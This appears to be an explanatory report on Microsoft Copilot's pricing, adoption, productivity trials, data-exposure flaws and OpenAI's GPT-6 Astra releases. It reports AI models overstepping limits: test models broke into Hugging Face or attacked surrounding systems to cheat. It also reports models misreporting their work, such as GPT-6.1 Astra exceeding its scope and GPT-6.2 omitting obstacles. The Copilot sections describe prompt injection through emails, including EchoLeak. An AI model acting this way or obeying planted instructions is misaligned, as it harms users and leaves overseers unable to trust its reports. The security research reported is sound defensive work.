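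Agents use far more computation than a single answer. As the Miami Herald explains, a chatbot answers and stops, while an agent goes on reading files, calling tools and checking its own work. The cost can also grow faster than the number of steps, because the model may have to process everything so far at each one. If every step adds 2,000 tokens to the prompt, 50 steps require

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2,550,000 input tokens,

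or 255 times as many as a question with 10,000 tokens of retrieved text. At Mistral Large 4's public price that costs about $1.80, and at GPT-6 Astra's about $25. Storing intermediate results from earlier steps can reduce this considerably, but a flat monthly fee still suits agents badly.

Judson Althoff, who runs Microsoft's commercial business, said he had Copilot research a speech for a retail conference, make the slides and build a 3D demonstration. The project used about 10,000 credits, Microsoft's unit for metered use, or roughly $100, according to Observer's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Offers Companies $7,500 in Credits* (2026). That is more than an ordinary Copilot subscription costs for three months. It may still be cheap compared with the staff time it replaced, but Althoff's figure doesn't include the time people spent checking the result.

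An Autopilot agent can have its own account, mailbox and file storage for 100 credits ($1) a month. Microsoft charges extra for sending email and using a model. Because an agent with a mailbox can act without anyone reviewing a draft first, permissions and monitoring matter more than they did for a writing aid.

### Subscriptions and metered use

Few large customers seem to pay the full $30. Mary Jo Foley, who covers Microsoft for the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft, reported in April and July 2026 that many get 20% to 40% off, which lowers the price to $18 to $24. At the full price, 30 million seats would bring in $10.8 billion a year. If every customer got such a discount, the total would be $6.5 to $8.6 billion. Microsoft's capital spending in the three months to September 2026 was $45.2 billion, though the equipment also serves its cloud customers.

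Whether $30 covers the cost of running the models depends on the model. An employee who asks 20 questions a day for 21 working days makes 420 requests a month. If each request includes 10,000 tokens of retrieved text and produces a 300-token answer, the month's requests would cost about $3 at Mistral Large 4's public prices and $48 at GPT-6 Astra's. Microsoft doesn't pay public prices for OpenAI's models, but the difference gives it a reason to send routine requests to cheaper models.

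Microsoft is adding usage charges for agents. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told analysts in April 2026 that any per-user business "will become a per-user and usage business", according to *Microsoft's Q3 FY26 Take-Aways* (Foley, 2026). The subscription still covers ordinary use, but Cowork, Code and Autopilot use credits that cost one cent each. The cost of a task depends on the model, the amount of text it processes and the number of actions it takes.

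Small companies have been slower to accept this than Microsoft hoped. Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft To Enable Usage-Based Billing By Default For Copilot Business* that Microsoft announced in September that new licences for businesses with up to 300 seats would have metered billing switched on by default from 2 November. Microsoft then postponed the change twice. Under the plan, each user can spend up to 4,000 credits ($40) a month unless someone changes the limit. The subscription itself costs these businesses about $21 per user a month, so a firm that keeps the default could see its bill nearly triple.

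A company that buys at least 300 seats of Microsoft 365 E7, a bundle that includes Copilot and costs $99 per user per month, can get $7,500 in free credits from Microsoft to use within six months. For 300 seats, that is $25 per person, a quarter of what Althoff's speech cost. The 300 seats cost $356,400 a year at list price.

In November 2026 Microsoft also began to limit how much people without a paid licence can use Copilot Chat. Millward (2026) reports in *Microsoft Starts Limiting Copilot Chat Usage For Users Without Paid Licenses* that the limits can vary during the day and that Microsoft doesn't publish them. Administrators can't see or change them, so a company can't reliably plan work around the free version.

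### What the seat count shows

A seat is one user's paid licence. Microsoft first published a count in January 2026, when it had sold 15 million seats, equal to 3.3% of its 450 million business subscribers. Foley (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* that the count excludes consumers and people who use only the free Copilot Chat. Microsoft said it had several times as many free business users as paid ones. It reported 20 million paid seats in April and 30 million in July, so it added twice as many between April and July as between January and April.

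Some of that growth may come from the E7 bundle. Foley reported in July that hundreds of large customers had bought millions of E7 seats in the two months after its launch. A company may choose the bundle for its security products and get Copilot with it. Large public contracts also add many seats at once. NHS England, which runs England's public health service, ordered 505,000 licences, equal to about 5% of the growth from April to July.

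With its October results, Microsoft reported that daily Copilot users had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). It also had over eight times as many customers with at least 50,000 seats as a year earlier. Microsoft did not give the number of daily users or a newer seat count, and in late November Observer was still citing the seat figure from July. Since seats had grown by half in the previous quarter, the rise in daily users could come mostly from new licence holders, with use per licence holder about the same as before.

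Windows Latest reported that 20% to 30% of paying users open Copilot in a given week, which would be about 1% of all business subscribers. This is the only published estimate of how many licence holders use it regularly. The claim is second-hand, and Microsoft has not confirmed it, as Hardwareluxx's *Microsoft 365 Business* notes. It is not implausible, though. In the experiment by Dillon and colleagues, weekly use settled at around 37% of the people who had received a licence, and those firms had volunteered to be early adopters, so use elsewhere may be lower.

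Nadella said in July that Copilot's "usage intensity" had reached the level of Outlook and Teams. This could be consistent with the experiment if he meant how much active users do with Copilot rather than what share of licence holders are active. Newer features may also have raised weekly use since the experiment.

The 7% share will also become harder to interpret, because some future Copilot seats will belong to people outside the 450 million. Companies have been able to buy Copilot without an underlying Microsoft 365 subscription since December 2026, according to Topedia Blog's *Licensing updates for Microsoft Cloud products* (2026).

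### How much time Copilot saves

The best evidence comes from an experiment by Dillon and colleagues, three of whom work at Microsoft and one at Harvard. Firms recruited 7,137 employees and assigned Copilot to about half of them at random. The researchers compared the two groups for six months using logs from Microsoft's software, which recorded how long people spent on email, in meetings and in Word. Random assignment matters because people eager to use Copilot may differ from their colleagues in ways that affect their work. The logs also meant that the researchers didn't have to rely on employees' memories of how they spent their time.

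Before the experiment, employees spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. Receiving Copilot reduced this by an average of 1.3 hours, counting employees who rarely or never used it. One in ten never did, and the typical employee used it in 39% of weeks. For those who used it in at least half the weeks, Dillon and colleagues estimate a reduction of 3.6 hours, or 31%.

They get the larger figure by dividing the average effect by the share of people whom the licence turned into regular users, which works out to about 36%:

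1.29 hours / 0.36 ≈ 3.6 hours.

This estimate is based on the assumption that only regular users saved time. If occasional users also saved some, the true figure for regular users is lower. The 1.3-hour figure doesn't depend on that assumption, so it is the safer number for an employer deciding whether to buy licences for everyone.

Employees with Copilot answered about as many email conversations as before, so they didn't save time by ignoring messages. Regular users also gained almost four hours a week of email-free time in blocks of at least half an hour. But time in meetings didn't change significantly, even though people used Copilot most in Teams. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier analysis of the experiment with 56 firms, found that meeting time fell significantly at some firms and rose at just as many.

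Dillon and colleagues think this is because people can change how they handle their own inbox, while shortening meetings requires colleagues to agree. The typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot. Results were not clearly different for people with more such colleagues, but even in that group only 37% of close colleagues had it, so the experiment could not show what happens when a whole team has Copilot.

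Regular users finished documents with several authors about 25% sooner, in nine days instead of twelve. The number of documents people completed hardly changed. The logs don't record content, so they can't show whether the emails and documents got better or worse.

British government departments have run several trials of their own, mostly by asking staff how much time they saved:

| Trial | Who received Copilot | Measure | Time saved per working day |
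|---|---|---|---|
| Dillon and colleagues, 66 firms | A random half of the participants | Software logs | 16 minutes (email only) |
| HMRC, the tax authority | 3,000 staff chosen at random | Staff estimates, adjusted for bias | About 12 minutes |
| Government Digital Service, 12 departments | 20,000 staff | Staff estimates, no comparison group | 26 minutes |
| Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) | 3,549 volunteers and nominees | Staff estimates, compared with non-users | 19 minutes |
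| NHS England | More than 30,000 staff | No method in the announcement | 43 minutes |

The largest government trial involved 20,000 UK civil servants and ran from October to December 2024. The reported time saving was 26 minutes a day, or more than two hours a week. Staff in an Australian government trial reported savings more than twice as large, according to *Copilot saved UK public servants less time than in Australia*. But the Australian participants had volunteered, which the Digital Transformation Agency's *Methodological limitations* lists as a source of bias.

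*An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) improved on this by surveying 2,535 people without Copilot as well as 1,716 users, and by adjusting for differences in job, grade and interest in AI. It still had no figures from before the trial, and the licences had gone to people who asked for them or whose managers and colleagues nominated them. Its headline figure is also hard to compare with the others. DWP reports an average saving of 19 minutes a day "across 8 routine tasks", but 26 minutes for searching and 25 for writing emails. Those two alone add up to 51 minutes, so the 19 minutes looks like an average per task. A daily total of 19 minutes would mean the other six tasks together took 32 minutes longer with Copilot.

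HMRC assigned its 3,000 licences at random and reported the lowest figure for time saved. After HMRC adjusted for uneven use and for who answered the survey, the savings staff reported came to 2% to 3% of their working week, or about an hour, according to Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*. Only 45% of licence holders responded.

Corrections like HMRC's can greatly change the estimated saving. If 45% of licence holders answer a survey and report saving 26 minutes a day, and the rest save nothing, the average is 12 minutes. People who like a tool are probably more willing to answer questions about it, so the true average is usually between those two figures. Staff may also misjudge how long a task would have taken without Copilot, and a comparison group only partly corrects for this.

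The results also depend on whose savings go into the average. Dillon and colleagues estimate that regular users save 3.6 hours a week, or 43 minutes a day, the same as NHS England's figure. Their average for everyone with a licence is 16 minutes a day. The 16 minutes cover only time in Outlook, so they exclude any time saved on meeting notes or lost correcting drafts in other programs. The jobs tested also differ. DWP tested Copilot on head-office staff and left out its Jobcentres, where people spend much of the day talking to the public.

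The choice of figure makes a big difference for a large buyer. NHS England's *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools* uses the 43-minute figure to justify the purchase. For 505,000 people, that would save about 360,000 hours a day, compared with about 100,000 at HMRC's rate.

If a Copilot licence costs $30 a month and saves even one hour a week, or about 4.3 hours a month, the employer breaks even when an hour of staff time is worth $7. This assumes that staff use the saved hour productively. The Department for Business and Trade (2025) gave out 1,000 licences, about 70% to volunteers and the rest to people selected at random. It found small time savings for most uses, with the largest on written work. However, some tasks took longer with Copilot, and the department found no evidence that the time saved had raised productivity, according to Civil Service World's *Copilot*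 (2025).

DWP's users said they spent the saved time on more valuable work such as planning and project delivery, but nobody measured the output. Dillon and colleagues cite a Danish study in which chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or hours, despite wide use at work. People may finish the same work with less effort. Staff can value that even if it doesn't show up in the employer's accounts. Microsoft reports that more than 80% of participants in the British cross-government trial didn't want to give up Copilot.

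These findings mostly describe an older product. The experiment by Dillon and colleagues ended in October 2024 and the DWP trial in March 2025, before Microsoft released Cowork or Autopilot. Microsoft now offers a preview tool that estimates how long each task would take a person and how much of it Copilot did. Finance departments will have these estimates for every task, but they come from the company that sells Copilot, and a controlled trial would be better evidence.

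### Changing the model inside the product

Copilot ran on OpenAI's models at launch, and Microsoft has since replaced or supplemented them several times. It added GPT-5 in August 2025, the month OpenAI released it. In September it added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, at first only in Researcher and in Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents. Hardwareluxx reports that the Claude models ran outside Microsoft's managed environment, so an administrator had to switch them on. Changing the model can therefore change which company's systems process a document.

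Microsoft also uses its own models. In July 2026, Nadella claimed that Microsoft's MAI-Code-1-Flash gave results comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on common Excel tasks, at lower cost (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*). Nadella's aim is that "every model is substitutable", so Microsoft keeps the memory, the retrieved context and the permitted actions in separate software and can replace the model without rebuilding the product.

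By October 2026, 90% of Copilot queries went through an automatic mode, in which the software, not the user, chooses a model for each task based on expected quality, speed and cost. A request to shorten a paragraph might go to a small, fast model, and one to compare three contracts to a reasoning model. Customers benefit if the software estimates the difficulty of each task correctly. But under a flat subscription Microsoft pays for the computation, so it has a reason to choose the cheaper model when the difficulty is unclear. For metered tasks it has the opposite incentive, because a more expensive model can increase the customer's bill.

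If a law firm carefully tests Copilot on one model before letting its staff use it, much of what it learns about file permissions and search will still apply after Microsoft changes the model, as long as Microsoft leaves those parts alone. However, the error rates the firm measured may no longer hold. After Google moved AI Overviews to Gemini 3, more of the answers were correct, but readers could confirm fewer of them from the linked sources. A firm that relied on checking the links would have been worse off after the change. A model's willingness to answer can change just as abruptly, as it did between two successive Claude models in Li's test of rare facts.

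Repeating the test helps, but takes more examples than most customers would expect. If the old model made a serious mistake in 10 of 200 summaries and the new one in 20 of another 200, the difference could just barely be due to chance. Automatic model selection makes testing harder, because if the software sends a tenth of requests to a particular model, only about 20 of the 200 test cases will reach it. Even if that model handles all 20 correctly, its true error rate could be as high as 14%.

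A cautious customer can rerun a fixed set of tests, based on its own documents and with known answers, after each change, giving more weight to tasks where a mistake would be expensive. This works only if the customer knows about the change. Being able to switch models protects against losing any one developer, but it didn't help in November 2026, when a fault in the services around the models disrupted Outlook, Exchange and Copilot for about 24 hours.

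### Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI

Microsoft's exclusive arrangement with OpenAI ended on 27 April 2026. OpenAI may now sell all its services through any cloud provider. Microsoft keeps its shares in OpenAI and can use OpenAI's technology and most advanced models until 2032, Foley reports. Nadella described this access as royalty-free because Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue.

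The change gave OpenAI more freedom than it gave Microsoft, which had already been offering Claude in Copilot for seven months. For Copilot's customers, it mainly means that OpenAI's models are no longer a reason to choose Microsoft, because OpenAI can offer the same models through Amazon or Google. OpenAI also sells work products that compete directly with Copilot. Microsoft's remaining advantage is that its software already holds the customer's mail, files and meetings.

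Microsoft and OpenAI cannot easily separate. In January 2026 Microsoft had $625 billion in unfulfilled cloud orders, and OpenAI accounted for 45%, or about $280 billion. OpenAI's models are also cheap for Microsoft, which has royalty-free access and pays only for the computing. To use Claude, it presumably has to pay Anthropic as well. That extra cost may affect the automatic mode, which balances cost against quality.

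### Bundling: Gemini in Google Workspace and the Australian case

Google's Gemini works inside Gmail, Docs, Sheets and Meet, and it can draw on a user's mail and stored files much as Copilot does. In January 2025 Google stopped selling it as a separate add-on, included it in its business subscriptions and raised their prices. The Business Standard plan went from $12 to $14 per user per month. Microsoft's plan of the same name has also cost $14 since July 2026, but the full Copilot adds about $21, for a total of $35.

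Google develops both the models and the office software, so it can replace a model without negotiating with another laboratory, but its customers depend on a single developer. Seat counts provide little information about demand for the AI features, and bundling removes even that, because every subscriber to a bundled plan gets Gemini whether or not they want it.

Microsoft did bundle Copilot into its consumer subscriptions, Microsoft 365 Personal and Family. In Australia, it raised the annual price of Personal from A$109 to A$159 and of Family from A$139 to A$179 when it added Copilot, and told subscribers that they could accept the new price or cancel. In October 2025 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft in the Federal Court over the change, alleging that it had misled about 2.7 million subscribers.

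According to the ACCC, Microsoft's messages did not mention a third option, a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price, which subscribers would see only after they had started to cancel. In November 2025 Microsoft apologised and offered refunds to people who switched to Classic. The ACCC objected to what Microsoft told its customers. It did not claim that adding an AI assistant to an existing subscription, or charging more for it, was unlawful in itself.

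## Confidential data exposed through Copilot, and the controls organisations use

Copilot can search everything an employee has permission to open, so one fault can expose a lot of material. In June 2025 researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw that let an outsider extract a company's internal data from Copilot by sending an email. In early 2026 a bug caused Copilot to summarise emails that companies had labelled confidential and told it to ignore. Microsoft fixed both problems, but researchers found more flaws like EchoLeak.

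### EchoLeak: an outsider's email treated as an instruction

Copilot's prompt combines the hidden instructions, the employee's request and the retrieved text into a single sequence of tokens. A language model may therefore treat the sentence "send me the latest budget" in a stranger's email as a request, whereas an ordinary mail program would only display it. Planting text in this way is called prompt injection. An attacker does not need an account at the company, because anyone can send an employee an email.

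In January 2025, the start-up Aim Security discovered that Copilot was vulnerable to an attack known as EchoLeak. The attacker only had to send an employee an email, and the employee did not have to click on anything, according to Goldman (2025) in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. Copilot could then retrieve internal information and pass it to the attacker. File permissions did not prevent this, because Copilot was using those of the employee who received the email. Aim called EchoLeak the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent.

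INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, rates the flaw critical, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft took five months to repair it. Goldman reports that Microsoft tried a fix in April and found further problems in May. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, considered five months very long for such a repair, but said the problem was so new that Microsoft had to find and brief the right teams. Aim waited for Microsoft to finish before publishing its findings.

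Microsoft says the flaw affected no customers. Its notice, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists the flaw as not exploited and tells customers they don't need to act because Microsoft had fixed it on its own servers. The claim that no customers were affected is plausible because Aim reported the flaw privately. However, Microsoft has an interest in making that claim, and outsiders can't check all its customers' records.

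Gruss blamed the design of AI agents, which process trusted and untrusted text together. He thought a lasting solution would require models that better distinguish instructions from data, or applications that impose limits on every agent. Until then, fixing one vulnerability may leave others open.

In June 2026 the security firm Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, another flaw that combined prompt injection with web security weaknesses. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that attackers could have used it to steal emails and authentication codes. On 3 December 2026 the researchers who had found EchoLeak, now at Cato Networks, reported three more zero-click flaws in Copilot. Microsoft had patched them between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knew of no affected customers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities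 Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the researchers nonetheless concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

### The emails labelled confidential

Companies can attach sensitivity labels such as "Confidential" to emails and documents. An administrator can then write a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that keeps Copilot from processing anything with a given label. In January 2026, these rules stopped working for emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders.

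Customers reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft blamed a "code issue" in an advisory on 3 February. By 10 February it was distributing a fix and expected to finish by 24 February, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). The rule had therefore failed for at least three weeks at some companies. Microsoft had not said how many customers were affected, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Read Confidential Emails Without Permission*.

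Other folders were unaffected. But sent emails often quote the messages they answer, so Copilot could presumably read some incoming mail too, as TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out.

*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports that Microsoft told ITPro nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. This is an important limit on the harm, since the emails were in the user's own folders. Microsoft's claim that its data protection policies had "remained intact" is harder to accept, because Copilot was not following the rule that was still in the settings.

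A company may have good reasons to keep a document away from an assistant, even when the employee using the assistant wrote the document. Suppose a lawyer asks Copilot to summarise the week's work, and the summary includes a settlement offer from a confidential email. If the lawyer forwards the summary to a colleague without noticing, the offer reaches someone who had no right to see it. A client's contract might also forbid any use of AI to process the client's data.

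The fault was an ordinary software error that a simple test could have caught. A writer at Office 365 for IT Pros sent a message labelled confidential about an invented "Project Bunny", then asked Copilot about the project. The fix had arrived by then, and Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents. Microsoft or a customer can repeat this test after every update. No comparable test can show that a model is safe from prompt injection, because an attacker can always word the next email differently.

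### Files that too many people can open

Both faults add to the older problem of files shared too widely, through folders open to the whole company, links that never expire and access that employees keep after leaving a project. Such oversharing often did little harm before Copilot made the files easy to find.

Prompt injection makes careless sharing more dangerous. If only five people in human resources can open a salary file, an attacker has to reach the assistant of one of those five, but if all 2,000 employees can open it, the assistant of any employee is enough. Labels are meant to protect data when permissions are too broad, but the email fault showed that they can fail without an administrator noticing.

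Many organisations have delayed or cancelled Copilot deployments over fears for confidential data. In a July 2026 survey by CoreView, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365, two thirds of organisations had done so. Of these, 73% (about half of all organisations surveyed) were worried that AI would bring up confidential information from inside the organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*. CoreView benefits from such worries, and its two-thirds figure combines short delays with cancellations. Gartner asked a narrower question in its survey and got a lower figure. Oversharing had delayed 40% of organisations by at least three months, according to IDM's *Copilot Gets Sensitive Data Guardrails in Purview*.

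### Would a larger model help?

A larger model would not have prevented the email fault, because the software selected emails it should have excluded and would have passed them to any model.

Training affects a model's resistance to prompt injection more than size or general capability does. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to plant instructions in material that an agent would read. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out a harmful action and concealed it. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least. Robustness depended more on the model family and training method than on raw capability.

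The difference between those rates matters, but attacks still succeeded against even the best model about once in 200 attempts, and an attacker can easily try many times by email. The competition made attacks easier by showing participants the whole conversation, which a stranger emailing a company would not see. It also tested models on set tasks, without the extra filters that a product like Copilot adds.

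Copilot's history also suggests that better models are not enough. Microsoft added GPT-5 and several newer models between the EchoLeak disclosure in June 2025 and the flaws reported in December 2026, yet the same type of attack still worked. The comparison is imperfect because Copilot also gained many features in that time and the researchers used AI agents to look for weaknesses, but both changes came from more capable models. An assistant that can create files and run code gives an attacker more ways to extract data than one that can only write a summary.

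Better models may make overshared files a bigger problem. A weak assistant might miss a badly named spreadsheet, while a stronger one can connect it with a chat message and a calendar entry and work out who is about to lose their job. The remedy is to correct the files' permissions, whichever model the company uses.

### What administrators can restrict and check

IDM notes that a DLP rule for confidential documents can't catch a document that nobody has labelled. Content that a label excludes from Copilot in certain Office programs can still be available in Teams and Copilot Chat, according to Microsoft documentation quoted in Briefly's *Copilot Chat bug bypasses DLP on 'Confidential' email*. An administrator therefore has to test each program separately.

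Microsoft is also introducing a DLP rule that stops Copilot from answering when an employee types a prompt containing sensitive data, such as a customer's card number. The rule helps against careless employees but does little against an attacker's email, which may contain nothing sensitive.

Restricted Content Discovery hides whole SharePoint sites, where companies store shared documents, from Copilot. A company could use it to hide its legal and personnel sites on the first day, without labelling every file in them. It doesn't correct the file permissions, so an employee who knows where a file is can still open it.

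Access reviews correct the permissions themselves. The owner of a site checks who can open it and removes people who no longer need access. The work is tedious, and a company with thousands of sites can't review them all at once. It makes sense to start with sites that hold sensitive material and are open to everyone, since those carry most of the risk.

Logs help a company find out afterwards what a person or an assistant has read, but they can have gaps. A flaw that came to light in August 2025 let users reach sensitive files through Copilot without leaving an entry in the audit log. Microsoft fixed the flaw but did not notify customers, according to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025). A company investigating a leak from that period might have relied on an incomplete log to clear an employee, with no reason to doubt the log.

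### Agent 365 and its 50 million agents

On 1 May 2026 Microsoft put Agent 365, a system for managing AI agents, on general sale. It keeps a registry of an organisation's agents, including those built on Amazon's and Google's platforms. @IT's *MicrosoftがAIエージェント管理で新製品 「野良AI」使用者の特定、ブロックに対応* reports that Agent 365, used with Microsoft's other security tools, can also find and block agents that employees have installed without permission, starting with OpenClaw.

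The registry shows what each agent from a connected platform is, where it came from, who owns it and which tools it uses. On some platforms, administrators can also see what people asked the agent to do, what it did and whether it succeeded, according to Microsoft (2026). Microsoft is giving these agents their own identities so a security team can withdraw an agent's access without locking out the employee who uses it. These controls work outside the model, so a planted instruction may change what an agent attempts but can't give it a permission it doesn't have.

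Nadella said in October 2026 that Agent 365 covered over 50 million agents, 30% more than in the previous quarter, Mint reported. That implies it already covered about 38 million soon after its launch that quarter. Companies can hardly have built and examined that many so quickly, so most were probably existing agents that the software imported.

The figure shows that Microsoft can list agents on a very large scale, but not how many are active, how many have access to confidential files or how many a person has ever checked. Microsoft hasn't explained whether it counts an agent that comes ready-made with Copilot once or once for every customer. In its November announcement, the company acknowledged that growth on this scale raises questions about who owns each agent, what risk it carries and whether it is worth the cost.

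Some human review is still feasible. Suppose a company has 10,000 agents. Spending ten minutes a year on each to confirm its owner, purpose and permissions takes about 1,700 hours, or roughly one full-time job. If every agent takes 20 actions a day and a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each, checking every action would take more than 200 people. If software instead flags one action in a thousand and each alert takes five minutes to review, two or three people can handle the alerts.

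The last option depends on the software flagging the right actions. Microsoft's protections against prompt injection failed to stop the attacks that Cato reported in December, so a reviewer who sees only alerts could miss the most serious cases. A company can reduce that risk by requiring a person's approval before an agent sends data outside the organisation or deletes anything, though this works only while requests are few enough for people to read. It can also check a random sample of actions that raised no alert.

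### Public bodies that restricted assistants

Public bodies have mostly restricted assistants for a different reason: they are concerned about where their data goes and what the supplier may do with it. In 2024 the US House of Representatives barred its staff from using the commercial version of Copilot. TechRadar's *US Congress bans staff from using Microsoft Copilot* reports that Catherine Szpindor, the chief administrative officer, cited the risk of data leaking to cloud services that the House had not approved. Her office planned to assess a government version separately.

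In February 2026 the European Parliament switched off built-in AI features, including writing assistants and web page summarisers, on the tablets and phones it issues to members and staff. Email and calendar apps kept working, and the Parliament did not name the manufacturers, according to The Next Web's *The European Parliament pulls back AI from its own devices* (2026). Its technical staff said some features sent data to outside servers for tasks the device could have done itself. They were still working out how much data the suppliers received and thought it safer to disable the features until they knew, as Computing's *European Parliament switches off AI features over data fears* reports.

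From 26 October 2026, Sweden's Government Offices, which serve the prime minister and the ministries, blocked the web versions of ChatGPT and Claude on work computers because they had no data protection agreements with the suppliers. Staff could still use Copilot, which had passed a security review, and some could reach ChatGPT and Claude through a government-controlled platform, according to Gulf News' *Sweden bans direct access to ChatGPT and Claude on government work computers*.

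Such an agreement limits what a supplier may do with the government's data, but it can't stop an outsider from misleading the assistant by email. When the Swedish restriction took effect, Microsoft had not yet patched two of the three flaws that Cato later disclosed. The Government Offices had tightened Copilot's security settings, but they did not publish the details, so it is unclear whether the changes would have blocked such an attack.

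## GPT-6 Astra and its successors: releasing a high-risk model as a work tool

Customers can choose which assistants their staff may use, but only from the models that developers release. In September 2026 OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Astra as an office tool, although it had concluded that the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI withheld the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

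### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI makes these decisions under its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules it wrote for itself and first published in December 2023. The framework covers three kinds of dangerous ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up the development of AI, which OpenAI calls self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical.

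In the framework's 2025 version, a High model could make existing ways of causing severe harm considerably easier. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Before releasing such a model, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce this risk. A Critical model could make a new kind of severe harm possible, so OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

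OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough for a Critical rating in cybersecurity. The first is that the model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. Safeguards for such a model have to prevent people from misusing it and also stop it from taking harmful actions nobody requested.

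| Model | Cybersecurity | Biological and chemical | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Critical | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | High | High |

The ratings depend on tests and expert judgement, so OpenAI can publish them while keeping its models' parameter counts secret. They don't depend on price either. GPT-6.2 Sol, the lighter model for everyday work, costs a fifth as much per token as GPT-6 Astra did. But in an internal test on recently disclosed browser flaws, Sol produced a working attack in 50.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 53.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

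### Two releases and a withheld model

In August OpenAI said it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It confirmed the rating on 1 September, after expert-led tests in which the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. In July, other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test, and OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks. It later paused training of its most capable models again and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports.

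On 3 September OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to approved members of Daybreak, its programme for cybersecurity specialists. Developers and subscribers to ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans were to follow within days. Users of the free version and the cheapest paid plan would not get it, according to *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* in The Straits Times.

OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that best followed people's intentions. One of its tests, based on the Hugging Face break-in, gave models very hard or impossible security tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

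In late September OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done. For example, an assistant asked to remove duplicates from a customer list would exceed its authority if it also emailed the customers. Skipping a file it couldn't open and then reporting that the list was finished would mislead the employee who asked.

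OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra through the API and to paying users of ChatGPT Work, its version of ChatGPT for office tasks, and Codex, its programming tool. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published a day later, describes stricter procedures. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It has also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI says the overhaul began with the July incident, so it is hard to tell which changes it made because of GPT-6.1.

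Both GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work, according to passages of OpenAI's safety report quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. This problem is similar to one of the two faults for which OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1. Because the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, it doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 is better than GPT-6.1.

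The High rating for self-improvement mainly affects OpenAI's laboratory. A model that helps build its successors could alter test results or give researchers a false account of an experiment, and the error could carry over into later models. Before using GPT-6.2 Astra more widely in-house, OpenAI better isolated its research systems and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them.

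### Safeguards for office users

An accountant who uses GPT-6.2 Astra to build a spreadsheet will rarely notice most of the safeguards. OpenAI trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and separate programs called classifiers check conversations for signs of misuse. The model refuses more kinds of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky.

Another set of classifiers checks for unauthorised behaviour by the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that this monitoring applies whenever customers use GPT-6 Astra with tools, and that it covers the model's intermediate reasoning as well as its actions. If the monitor flags something, a ChatGPT user may have to review the action before the task continues. In software that another company has built on the API, the task stops. An agent could therefore stop after sending 40 of 100 invoices, and the software's maker has to make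 sure someone finds out which 40 were sent.

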